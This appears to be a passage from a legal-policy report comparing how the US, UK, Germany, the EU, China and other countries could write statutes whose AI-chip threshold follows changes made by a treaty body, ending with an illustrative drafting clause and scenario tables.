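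A few words in a statute can determine whether it follows changes to a treaty. Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* defines the Convention "as amended from time to time", so it clearly includes later amendments, which the British definition leaves in doubt. The Irish Statute Book's *Chemical Weapons Act, 1997* (1997) instead bans unauthorised production and possession of chemicals listed in its own First Schedule, so a new entry in the treaty can't extend that ban until the Irish list is changed too.

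Canada and Australia also have general laws on whether a regulation may adopt an outside document as it changes. Australia's Legislation Act 2003 normally allows this only for certain Australian legislation. For any other document, including a treaty body's list, a regulation can adopt only the version that exists when the regulation is made, unless the parent statute provides otherwise. Since 2015, Canada's Statutory Instruments Act has let regulations adopt most outside documents either as they stand on a given date or as they are amended over time.

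In return, Canada gave people an unusually direct defence. The regulator must make the adopted document accessible, and nobody can be convicted or fined under it unless, at the time of the alleged offence, it was accessible as the law requires or was otherwise accessible to that person. If the university laboratory with 12 H100s were in Toronto, and a regulation adopted the treaty's threshold as amended, prosecutors couldn't rely on a change that appeared only in a Director-General's unpublished letter. But they could rely on a change that the government had posted online, even if the laboratory had never read it.

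### China's catalogue

MIRI's draft would make the United States and China the founding members of the Executive Council, so the United States would care how quickly a new threshold could apply to Chinese owners. For chemicals, China's executive branch controls the whole process. Under regulations that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 1995, the ministry in charge of the chemical industry proposes the list of controlled chemicals and publishes it once the State Council approves. In June 2020, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a new catalogue with the Novichok entries as its Order No. 52, without a vote by the National People's Congress, the national legislature.

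China's Legislation Law reserves some matters for the legislature, including the definition of crimes and punishments. In practice, though, a criminal statute can refer to a list that the executive keeps. The Criminal Law names several drugs, such as heroin, and then covers other addictive narcotic and psychotropic substances that the state controls. When Chinese agencies put all fentanyl-related substances under control on 1 May 2019, the drug offences expanded to cover them without the legislature amending the Criminal Law.

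A Chinese ministry could probably copy a threshold of 8 H100-equivalents within days. The Export Control Law of 2020 already lets officials impose temporary controls of up to two years on unlisted goods, with the State Council's approval. A domestic law could use the same method for emergency changes.

Although the Chinese government can change its list easily, it can also choose not to. Chinese law bars owners from suing to annul regulations, and no court is likely to order the State Council to follow a treaty. The United States could see whether China had published the new number, but it would have to rely on the agreement's monitors to find out whether anyone was enforcing it.

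### Ambulatory references for ships

British lawyers call a dynamic reference an *ambulatory reference*, because it moves with the text it refers to. The clearest modern example is in shipping, where the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, regularly revises its safety and pollution rules.

Before 2015, Britain had to legislate each time international shipping rules changed, and it fell behind. In Hansard's *Deregulation Bill Debate* (2014), Lord Greenway told the House of Lords that inspectors in foreign ports could challenge British ships for failing to meet the latest rules, while Britain couldn't enforce the same rules against foreign ships in its own ports. He also argued that automatic updating would stop officials from adding their own requirements each time they wrote a change into British law. The official notes to *Section 106* of the Deregulation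 Act 2015 give similar reasons, describing the old system as confusing, slow and costly to run.

The UK Parliament dealt with changing treaties through section 306A of the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995*, which lets ministers who already have power to make shipping regulations refer in them to an international instrument "as modified from time to time". The section doesn't adopt any treaty itself, and Parliament can still examine each regulation that includes such a reference.

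The section deals with two problems that American statutes have left to the courts. It treats an instrument as modified both when its text changes and when "supplementary provision made under the instrument takes effect". That wording would probably have covered the methyl bromide decisions that the D.C. Circuit refused to enforce, and it might cover an emergency order from MIRI's Director-General. The section also lets a regulation specify when a modification counts as taking effect, so ministers could give owners 60 days' grace without writing a new rule for every change.

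The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Merchant Shipping (Special Measures to Enhance Maritime Safety)* (2024) describes the safeguards for one set of these regulations, made under SOLAS, the main ship-safety convention. British officials consult industry and unions on their negotiating position and can oppose a change at the IMO. If Britain formally objects to a pending change, the minister will make a regulation to keep it out of British law. If Britain accepts the change, the government announces it in advance to both Houses and publishes a guidance note. These notes matter to shipowners because a breach is a criminal offence and officials can detain the ship.

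These announcements give Parliament little time to object. On 16 December 2025 the minister Keir Mather, in *Changes to international maritime law*, told Parliament about more than a dozen sets of changes, most of which took effect sixteen days later, on 1 January 2026. Shipowners had much longer to prepare, because the IMO had adopted the changes well before the announcement, some of them in 2023.

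Many of the changes also exempt existing equipment. The requirement for electronic inclinometers, which record how far a ship rolls, applies to newly built container ships and bulk carriers of at least 3,000 gross tonnage. New ventilation standards apply to enclosed lifeboats installed from 2029. Owners of older ships don't have to act on either rule, whereas a cut in the chip threshold is meant to affect hardware that people already own.

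Whether Britain can keep a treaty change out of its own law without breaching the treaty depends on whether the treaty lets it object. Under SOLAS, a government that objects to a technical amendment in time generally isn't bound by it, so Britain can leave the change out. MIRI's draft gives countries outside its Council no such right, so a minister who made a regulation to block a new threshold would put Britain in breach.

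Ambulatory references also have no effect until someone makes the first regulation. The Department for Transport acknowledges in its memorandum that the requirements it covers, such as permanent identification numbers for ships, had never been put into British law, even though British ships already complied. For years after Parliament passed section 306A, a Lords committee pressed the department about its backlog of unimplemented maritime rules. Ministers still use ambulatory references, including in the draft *Merchant Shipping (Safety of Navigation) Regulations 2027*.

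### Germany and the beef labels

German courts limit dynamic references more strictly than British courts do, especially in criminal law. Article 80 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, lets parliament authorise the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments to issue regulations. It doesn't list treaty bodies among the permitted recipients of this power, and the authorising statute must specify the power's content, purpose and extent.

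Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has been wary of outside rule-makers for decades. In a 1983 case about benefits for former miners, it held that a legislature may not leave citizens wholly subject to rules made by employers and unions whom they neither elected nor joined. A statute may refer to such rules, including later changes to them, only if the legislature has already settled most of their content.

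The leading criminal case concerned beef labelling. European Union rules required sellers to state information such as the beef's origin. A German statute made breaches of directly applicable EU rules in this field punishable by up to a year in prison, but only where a ministry regulation had named the particular breach as a crime. A citizen therefore had to read the statute, the regulation and the EU rules together to find out what was punishable.

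On 21 September 2016 the Constitutional Court struck the provision down. The Basic Law allows punishment only if a law defined the offence beforehand, and allows imprisonment only under a statute passed by parliament. The court objected mainly that parliament had set the penalty but left the ministry to decide which conduct to punish. It objected less to the chain of documents, and it did not prohibit dynamic references altogether.

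In March 2020 the court upheld a similar-looking offence in food law. That statute punished breaches of EU rules only if those rules matched, in substance, prohibitions that the statute authorised the ministry to make. Parliament had therefore decided what kinds of conduct could become criminal, and the ministry only filled in the details.

A German law could make it a crime to keep a covered chip cluster outside a declared facility. If it described the conduct and left only the number to change, it would be closer to the 2020 case. A law that punished any breach of "the agreement's current hardware rules" that a ministry chose to name would be closer to the 2016 case. Even the better version would need a justification for letting a foreign council, which Article 80 doesn't mention, set the number.

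Article 24 of Germany's Basic Law may provide a legal basis for delegating power abroad that the United States lacks. It expressly allows the federation to transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by statute, whereas in the United States that power would have to be inferred because the Constitution doesn't mention it. German lawyers could still dispute whether a council of two foreign governments was a suitable recipient.

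The Constitutional Court has also considered how far a treaty can develop after parliament approves it. In 2001 members of the German parliament argued that the government should have sought their approval for NATO's 1999 strategy, which extended the alliance's role to crises outside its members' territory. The court disagreed, because the strategy didn't amend the treaty and stayed within the programme that parliament had approved. It warned that any development beyond that programme would need parliament's consent again. By that test, cutting the threshold from 16 to 8 would probably be acceptable, but a series of cuts that brought in single chips might not be.

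Germany often avoids these questions by having a domestic official make the change. Its narcotics law lists controlled drugs in annexes. The federal government normally needs the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, to add a drug. The health ministry can amend the annexes without that consent if a change to the United Nations drug conventions requires it. In urgent cases, the ministry can also add a drug for up to a year. Possessing a listed drug without permission can bring a prison sentence, so a United Nations listing can lead to criminal liability once a domestic official has acted, as in the United States.

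### The European Union's delegated acts

The European Union could probably apply a changed treaty list without waiting for its 27 national legislatures, because EU regulations bind companies directly. EU lawmakers can also let the European Commission, the Union's executive, update a list or number through *delegated acts*, which Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows for changes to a law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power. The European Parliament and the Council, in which national ministers sit, can each block a delegated act or revoke the power.

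The EU's Regulation 2021/821 requires exporters to obtain licences for the dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) listed in its Annex I. It lets the Commission amend the annex in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the supplier groups or under treaties. Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and can extend that by two more. The Commission normally updates the annex once a year.

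The Commission's 2025 update added items that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not formally adopted, including quantum computers, some chip-making equipment and certain advanced integrated circuits. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so Russia could block new controls after its invasion of Ukraine. The Commission reasoned that the EU's member states had accepted these controls even though the group as a whole couldn't adopt them. The update took effect on 15 November 2025, after neither Parliament nor the Council objected.

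An exporter of quantum computers could argue that this stretched the power. A commitment that states accept "as members" of a group ordinarily means one the group has made, and Wassenaar had made none. The Commission can reply that a state can commit itself to a control while another member is preventing a formal decision. The argument is plausible, but it changes the effect of the reference by letting the EU list move ahead of the international list, rather than follow it, when one government blocks a decision.

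If the United States or China vetoed a lower threshold under MIRI's draft, the effect in Europe would depend on how much power European law gave the Commission. If the Commission could copy only changes that the treaty's Council had adopted, the veto would also keep the European threshold unchanged. A broader power would let Europe lower its own threshold to 8 while the treaty's stayed at 16. The treaty would not prevent this, since an owner who obeyed the stricter limit would also obey the looser one.

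The closest European precedent for a numerical AI threshold is in the EU's AI Act of 2024, though the Act does not implement a treaty. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities, and so may pose systemic risks, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times the computation that MIRI's draft would prohibit. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technological change makes this necessary, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, which would also make a chip threshold out of date.

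Besides changing the threshold, the Commission can add benchmarks and indicators and revise the criteria it uses to designate models that fall below it. A similar power over chips would cover a memory test. Under the AI Act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a change, extendable by another three, so the procedure would be of little use in a thirty-day emergency.

Crossing the AI Act's threshold also has milder consequences than crossing MIRI's. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can rebut the presumption that its model poses systemic risks. Under MIRI's proposal, the owner of 12 H100s couldn't be exempted from a limit of 8 by showing that its research was harmless.

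European judges could still find that a change was too important for the Commission to make. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules that let border guards stop and search ships at sea, because the Council had adopted them under a power to make detailed measures. The judges held that the legislature must make political choices, including whether to grant powers that interfere significantly with people's fundamental rights. Parliament and the Council would therefore have to decide whether inspectors may enter private computer rooms and whether officials may order owners to move their chips. The Commission could then adjust, within limits, the number of chips that triggers those powers.

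### Which limits are peculiar to the United States

Some of the American objections have no close equivalent elsewhere. Few countries require two thirds of an upper house to approve a treaty, so letting a treaty body change a number rarely bypasses a supermajority vote. The argument that a foreign inspector is an unappointed "officer" depends on the wording of the Appointments Clause. British courts wouldn't strike down an Act of Parliament for giving away too much power, because Parliament is legally supreme. The limits in Britain are political, such as criticism from a committee or a vote to annul a regulation.

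Canada has a written constitution, but its Supreme Court has been permissive about statutes that adopt another legislature's rules. In *Coughlin v. Ontario Highway Transport Board* (1968), it upheld a federal statute that had provincial boards license trucking between provinces under provincial rules, including later changes to those rules. As in *United States v. Sharpnack*, though, the adopted law was domestic.

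Many legal systems require fair notice. Britain, Germany and Ireland all belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishment for conduct that wasn't a crime when it occurred. In a 2020 advisory opinion requested by Armenia's constitutional court, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a criminal law may define an offence by referring to other provisions, as long as people can work out from the provisions together, with legal advice if necessary, what conduct would make them liable. An unpublished emergency threshold would fail that test almost anywhere in Europe, and one enforced an hour after publication would be hard to defend.

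Ireland, like the United States, limits how far its legislature can delegate lawmaking power. Its constitution gives the sole power to make laws to its parliament, the Oireachtas, and its courts ask whether a statute contains "principles and policies" to guide the official who fills in the details. Irish drug law let the government add substances to the controlled list by order. In March 2015, in a case about a stimulant related to mephedrone, the Court of Appeal held that this gave the government too much power.

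The orders made under that power also became invalid. Possessing ecstasy, ketamine and many other drugs was legal in Ireland for about a day, until the Oireachtas passed an emergency statute that put them back on the list. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2016, finding enough guidance in the drug law as a whole.

An adverse ruling on a chip statute could have the same effect. Suppose a regulator had lowered the threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, then 5, then 3, and a court struck down the power to revise it. The threshold would return to 16 at once, and every owner with between 3 and 16 H100-equivalents could lawfully remove their chips from the declared facilities until the legislature acted.

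## Drafting a definition that can change while the legislature keeps control

Congress can attach conditions to a statute that lets someone else revise the chip threshold, and most of the conditions it might want are lawful. The main exception is a veto that bypasses the President, which Congress had written into 196 statutes by 1975. Delay is often a bigger problem than legality, because the United States may be in breach of the treaty for as long as a condition holds up the change at home.

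### Conditions that Congress can set in advance

The simplest condition is an outer limit. Suppose the statute lets a regulator adopt the treaty's threshold as long as it is between 4 and 16 H100-equivalents. A cut to 8 could then take effect without a vote in Congress, but a cut to 3 would need a new law. This band should help the statute pass the intelligible-principle test, because Congress has chosen the lowest number that can apply. It also causes no delay while the treaty's number stays inside it. But if the threshold has to fall by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it would go from 16 to 4 in about fifteen months. A band reaching down to 1 would last two and a half years, but it would let officials regulate anyone with two H100s.

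Congress can also state a purpose and list criteria. For example, it might let officials lower the threshold only as far as necessary to stop a prohibited training run from finishing undetected in an unmonitored room. That would help the government defend the statute, and a university could rely on it in court. But criteria can conflict with a duty to adopt the treaty's definition. If the treaty body sets the threshold at 8 and the regulator thinks 10 would have been enough, the regulator must either ignore the criteria or put the United States in breach of the treaty. Criteria are more useful before the treaty body decides, as a guide to what the American representative should accept.

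How long an American official takes to make a required finding depends on its subject. The Secretary of Commerce could probably find within days that the treaty body acted within its powers and that the change binds the United States. Weighing the effects on research, security and competition could take as long as the DEA has taken to act on some UN drug listings, which in one case was five years.

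Under a *report-and-wait* provision, an official sends the change to Congress, and it takes effect only after a set period in which Congress can pass a law to stop it. The U.S. Supreme Court approved this method in *Sibbach v. Wilson & Co.* (1941), a case about procedural rules for the federal courts. Congress used such a period in 1973 to stay the proposed federal rules of evidence, which it later revised. Condition 23 requires reports to the Senate on new chemicals but no waiting period. The waiting period need not add any delay if it runs at the same time as the owners' period to comply.

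Congress could also make each new threshold expire after a set period, such as two years, unless it confirms the change by law. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court listed time limits among the lawful ways to control an agency. It also quoted James Madison's prediction that legislators would limit doubtful laws "to require renewal instead of repeal". Members who oppose a threshold that the President supports would no longer need the two thirds of each house normally required to override a veto, because the threshold would expire unless a majority in each house voted to keep it. But Congress often fails to pass bills for reasons unrelated to their merits. If a budget fight filled the week in which a threshold of 8 expired, the number would return to 16, and the United States would be in breach even though nobody had chosen that result.

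The remaining option is for Congress to control the American vote by ordering the US member of the treaty's Executive Council to veto any cut below 4 that Congress hasn't approved by law. This is fast, and it avoids a breach because a change that the United States vetoes never binds it. But presidents may not obey. For decades, Congress has told American representatives at the World Bank to oppose certain loans, and presidents have often treated these instructions as advice, arguing that the Constitution puts them in charge of negotiations. President Obama took that position in 2009, and the House voted 429 to 2 for an amendment meant to make the administration comply. Congress takes less constitutional risk if it leaves the President free to vote and decides only which changes take effect in domestic law.

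### Why Congress can't keep a veto for itself

Before 1983, Congress often relied on the *legislative veto*. A statute would give an official some power and let one or both houses cancel a particular use of it by a resolution that never went to the President.

Jagdish Rai Chadha, a citizen of Kenya, had overstayed a student visa. The immigration service found that Chadha qualified to stay and suspended the deportation, as it did for 339 other people. The House then passed a resolution rejecting six of the 340 suspensions, including Chadha's. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this resolution was legislation because it altered "the legal rights, duties, and relations of persons" outside Congress. As legislation, it was invalid because neither the Senate nor the President had approved it.

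An official's decision doesn't need approval from both houses of the legislature, partly because judges can check that it stays within the statute. Judges can't check a one-house veto in this way.

The same reasoning applies to a *concurrent resolution*, which passes both houses but doesn't go to the President. A chip statute that let Congress cancel a cut to 8 this way would almost certainly be invalid. Requiring a concurrent resolution to approve each cut would fail too. Congress tried that for deportations in 1948 and soon found it unworkable, because the Attorney General submitted thousands of cases a year. A treaty body might revise a chip threshold only once or twice a year, so Congress could conceivably vote on every change, as long as it did so by passing a law.

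### The veto in the collision rules

Congress once attached a legislative veto to amendments to a treaty, the 1972 convention on preventing collisions at sea. The convention sets rules on matters such as ships' lights and navigation in narrow channels. An amendment approved by two thirds of the assembly of the International Maritime Organization takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, and it doesn't bind a country that objects.

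Congress had kept the previous navigation rules, from 1960, in a statute and had to pass a law for every change. A 1976 bill would have let the President proclaim amendments instead, but it also let either house of Congress force the President to object to one. *International Navigational Rules Act of 1976* (Cannon, 1976) sets out the agencies' conflicting advice to President Ford. The State Department considered this one-house veto unconstitutional. The Transportation Department replied that the veto would only stop a treaty from changing through the President's inaction, and wouldn't cancel anything an official had done. It also feared that if Ford rejected the bill, Congress might go back to writing the rules into statute, and American ships would then follow different rules from other countries' ships.

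The Transportation Department had a point, since the House in *Chadha* overruled a decision that an official had already made. But a resolution under the 1976 bill would still have compelled the President to file an objection, creating a legal duty without a law. Ford vetoed the bill, objecting in the White House statement that "a bare majority of one house" could reverse the President's decisions.

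In 1977, Congress passed a new version, *Public Law 95-75*, which required a concurrent resolution of both houses for a legislative veto. Carter signed it, but in *International Navigational Rules Act of 1977* (1977) he recorded "serious constitutional reservations" about the veto.

In January 1983, five months before the *Chadha* decision, the White House was preparing to send Congress 55 amendments, many of which relaxed the lighting rules. The draft letter promised that the United States would object to them if Congress disapproved. Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, advised that the President could notify Congress and wait sixty days but shouldn't concede that a resolution of disapproval would have any effect (*JGR/Maritime Regulations*, 1983). The counsel's office proposed that the President instead promise to proclaim the amendments "in the absence of a duly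 enacted law to the contrary". Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments* (1988) and Bush's *Message to the Congress Transmitting an Amendment* (1990) used the same words.

The section, in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* title, still contains the veto. Congress amended the section in 2002, but only to update the name of a House committee. In practice, presidents treated the veto as a report-and-wait provision. The rest of the section works much as a chip statute might. The President publishes an amendment in the Federal Register, and it has effect "as if enacted by statute" from the date in the proclamation.

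The Act also ends Congress's sixty days early if necessary, so that Congress finishes ten days before the treaty's deadline for an American objection. MIRI's draft sets no deadline for a Council member to use its veto, so negotiators would have to add one before Congress could copy this rule.

### What a joint resolution can do instead

A *joint resolution* goes to the President like a bill, so Congress can lawfully use one to reject a change. After *Chadha*, Congress replaced concurrent resolutions with joint ones in many statutes, including those on arms exports. Hathaway argues that this gave Congress nothing new, because it can always pass a law to override an agreement in domestic law. Presidents will also usually veto a resolution against a decision they have just made. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three joint resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates,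 and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

The old legislative veto worked mostly as a threat. Hathaway notes that Congress never used it to reject an arms sale, but presidents reduced quantities or removed components to avoid a fight. A joint resolution is a weaker threat, but it can still be worth having if the statute guarantees a prompt vote, because party leaders then can't quietly keep the objection from reaching the floor.

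Congress already has a procedure like this for most agency rules, under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Once a disapproval becomes law, the agency can't issue substantially the same rule again unless a later law authorizes it. If Congress rejected a rule adopting a treaty threshold of 8, the regulator would need a new law to adopt it again, even though the treaty still required it.

Some members of Congress want a similar power over AI chip exports. The House's AI Overwatch Act, which shares its name with S. 4456, would give Congress 30 days to block sales of advanced chips to China and several other countries by joint resolution (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI Overwatch Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*). The committee advanced the bill in January 2026. Because the administration would already have decided to approve the sale, Congress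 would probably need two thirds of each house to override a veto and stop it.

Congress has much more control if a change requires a joint resolution of *approval*, because the change has no domestic effect until both houses agree. This process is too slow for routine changes but suits large ones.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below combines several of these controls. It is an illustration only and comes from no bill or treaty.

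> **Illustrative clause**
>
> (a) *Initial threshold.* No person may keep a covered chip cluster outside a declared facility. A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips, grouped as Article II of the Agreement provided on the date of this Act, with a combined Total Processing Performance above 253,440 (16 H100-equivalents).
>
> (b) *Registration.* Any person who keeps more than 4 H100-equivalents, grouped in the same way, shall register them with the Secretary of Commerce.
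>
> (c) *Changes within the band.* If the United States agrees in writing to a treaty change that sets the threshold between 4 and 16 H100-equivalents, inclusive, the Secretary shall adopt the new number by a rule published in the Federal Register. The Secretary shall publish the rule within 30 days after the change binds the United States and send it to Congress the same day.
>
> (d) *Other changes.* No other treaty change to this definition has effect under this Act until Congress approves it by a joint resolution that becomes law.
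>
> (e) *Time to comply.* The Secretary shall notify each registered owner whom a rule newly covers. That owner has 120 days after publication to move the cluster to a declared facility or to accept monitoring on site.

Without subsection (b), officials wouldn't know who owned between 8 and 16 H100-equivalents when the threshold fell. Congress would set the registration threshold itself, so it wouldn't depend on the treaty body or the Secretary. The drawback is that anyone with more than about $125,000 worth of H100s, at 2025 prices, would have to register.

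Because subsection (c) requires written agreement, the government couldn't treat an American representative's silence as consent. Changes the United States voted against, and emergency changes made by the Director-General alone, would go to Congress under subsection (d). The clause has no expiry date because the band already limits how far the Secretary can go.

Subsection (e) doesn't offer the cheapest way to comply, which would be to move four of the laboratory's chips to another building. Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues bars governments from splitting up chips so that a covered cluster no longer counts as one. The ban appears in a paragraph about the first 120 days of the agreement, so it may not apply to later cuts, but a careful drafter wouldn't rely on that. Article V also requires 14 days' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, and its approval, before anyone transfers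 AI chips. The wait would use up part of the laboratory's 120 days.

Owners might also be entitled to payment. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use *eminent domain*, the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. A full statute would need to specify who pays for moving the chips and for any loss of their use.

### The laboratory under four statutes

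Suppose again that the treaty body cuts the threshold from 16 to 8, the United States agrees in writing, and the cut binds it on 1 March. The laboratory has 12 H100s in one room. The regulatory example gives the regulator 60 days to copy the change and owners another 30 days to comply.

| Statute | Who decides | When the laboratory's duty begins | Treaty breach if nothing happens at home | Main legal risk |
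|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition of 16 | Congress | When a new law takes effect | Yes | Very little |
| Dynamic reference | The treaty body, with American agreement | 1 March | No gap in the law, but officials must still enforce it | Delegation abroad and lack of notice |
| Updating by regulation | The regulator | 30 May at the latest, if the regulator meets the deadline | Yes | Delay, or a dispute over the regulator's choices |
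| Combined clause | The Secretary, within Congress's band | 29 July at the latest, if the Secretary meets the deadline | Yes | A challenge to the power to change the number, probably a weak one |

The combined clause takes longest of the last three because it gives owners time to comply, not because of Congress's controls. The Secretary has to publish the new number by 31 March, a month earlier than the regulator in the other example. The United States would still be in breach during the 150 days if the treaty required compliance on 1 March. The American representative could prevent this by agreeing only to cuts that take effect at least 150 days later.

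### Three harder changes

MIRI's suggested memory limit of 1,280 GB wouldn't affect the laboratory's 12 H100s. Twelve H200s would exceed it, because they have the same TPP but carry 141 GB each, or 1,692 GB in total. If the laboratory had bought H200s instead and the treaty adopted the criterion on 1 March, the results would be as follows.

| Statute | Who decides | When the laboratory's duty begins | Treaty breach if nothing happens at home | Main legal risk |
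|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition | Congress | When a new law takes effect | Yes | Very little |
| Dynamic reference | The treaty body | 1 March, if the reference covers the whole definition | No gap in the law if it does | The treaty body has changed what the law measures |
| Updating by regulation | The regulator, if the statute allows new criteria | After a new rule and the time to comply | Yes | The regulator may have power only over the number |
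| Combined clause | Congress, under subsection (d) | When a joint resolution becomes law, or later if it allows time | Yes | Very little |

Congress could avoid part of this delay by including a memory limit, with its own band, in the original statute. Members already use memory measures for exports. PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act* lists memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more among the bill's criteria. But members are unlikely to foresee every adjustment. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June added an exclusion for ordinary central processors, which the bill's earlier text did not single out.

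A thirty-day emergency cut to the threshold is harder to accommodate. In this example, the laboratory again has 12 H100s, and the Director-General lowers the threshold to 8 on 1 March without American agreement.

| Statute | Who decides | When the laboratory's duty begins | Treaty breach if nothing happens at home | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition | Congress | Probably never | Yes, for up to 30 days | Very little |
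| Dynamic reference | The Director-General | 1 March, if the statute covers emergency orders | No gap in the law if it does | Lack of notice, and power in the hands of a foreign official |
| Updating by regulation | The regulator | Probably never, because the cut expires first | Yes, for up to 30 days | A rushed rule without fair notice |
| Combined clause | Congress, under subsection (d) | Probably never | Yes, for up to 30 days | Very little |

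A breach of this kind may be worth accepting. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s need 730 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so 12 could perform about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> in thirty days. That is above the level at which monitoring begins but only about 3% of the prohibited amount. The danger would be greater if many small owners pooled their chips. To address that, Congress could authorize the Secretary to issue a temporary order forbidding registered owners to network their chips with other sites. An American official would be answerable for the order, and owners could obey it without moving any hardware.

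Loosening the threshold creates the opposite problem. Suppose the treaty body cut the threshold to 8 last year, and each domestic system responded as in the first table. On 1 March this year, with American agreement, the treaty body raises it back to 16.

| Statute | Who decides | When the laboratory's duty ends | Treaty breach if nothing happens at home | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition of 16 | Nobody needs to act | It never had one | No, and last year's breach stops | Very little |
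| Dynamic reference | The treaty body, with American agreement | 1 March | No | Congress may not have wanted weaker limits |
| Updating by regulation | The regulator | When the regulator changes the rule | No | The laboratory may challenge a refusal to raise the limit |
| Combined clause | The Secretary | On publication, due by 31 March | No | The laboratory may sue if the Secretary is late |

American law can be stricter than the treaty without breaching it, so Congress can require its own approval before the definition is loosened. Under the illustrative clause, a return to 16 is within the Secretary's band, but an increase to 24 would need a joint resolution.

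### If a court strikes down the updating power

Courts that find part of a statute unconstitutional usually leave the rest in force if it can work alone and Congress would have wanted it to. The immigration law in *Chadha* had a *severability clause*, which provided that the rest of the law would stand if any part was held invalid. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the House's veto and left the Attorney General with the power to suspend deportations. Justice Rehnquist dissented, arguing that Congress had never meant to grant the power without the veto.

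The same thing could happen with chips. If Congress attached an unlawful veto to the Secretary's power and a court removed only the veto, the Secretary would have more freedom than Congress intended. Congress can prevent this by providing that the power ends if a court strikes down the veto.

If a court instead struck down subsection (c) and left the rest of the illustrative clause in force, the threshold would return to 16 and the laboratory could take its chips out of monitoring, as in the Irish example. Prosecutors couldn't punish owners for ignoring the invalid rule. The United States would breach the treaty until Congress itself enacted a threshold of 8.

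The registration duty would survive because Congress set its threshold in the statute, so officials would still know who owned the chips. The court might also give Congress time to respond. When the Supreme Court held in *Northern Pipeline* (1982) that Congress had given bankruptcy judges too much power, it postponed the effect of its ruling for more than three months. Congress could prepare for such a ruling by guaranteeing that both houses would vote within days on any threshold a court set aside. But restoring the threshold would require a new law, so the laboratory's chips could stay unmonitored if either house refused to pass it.
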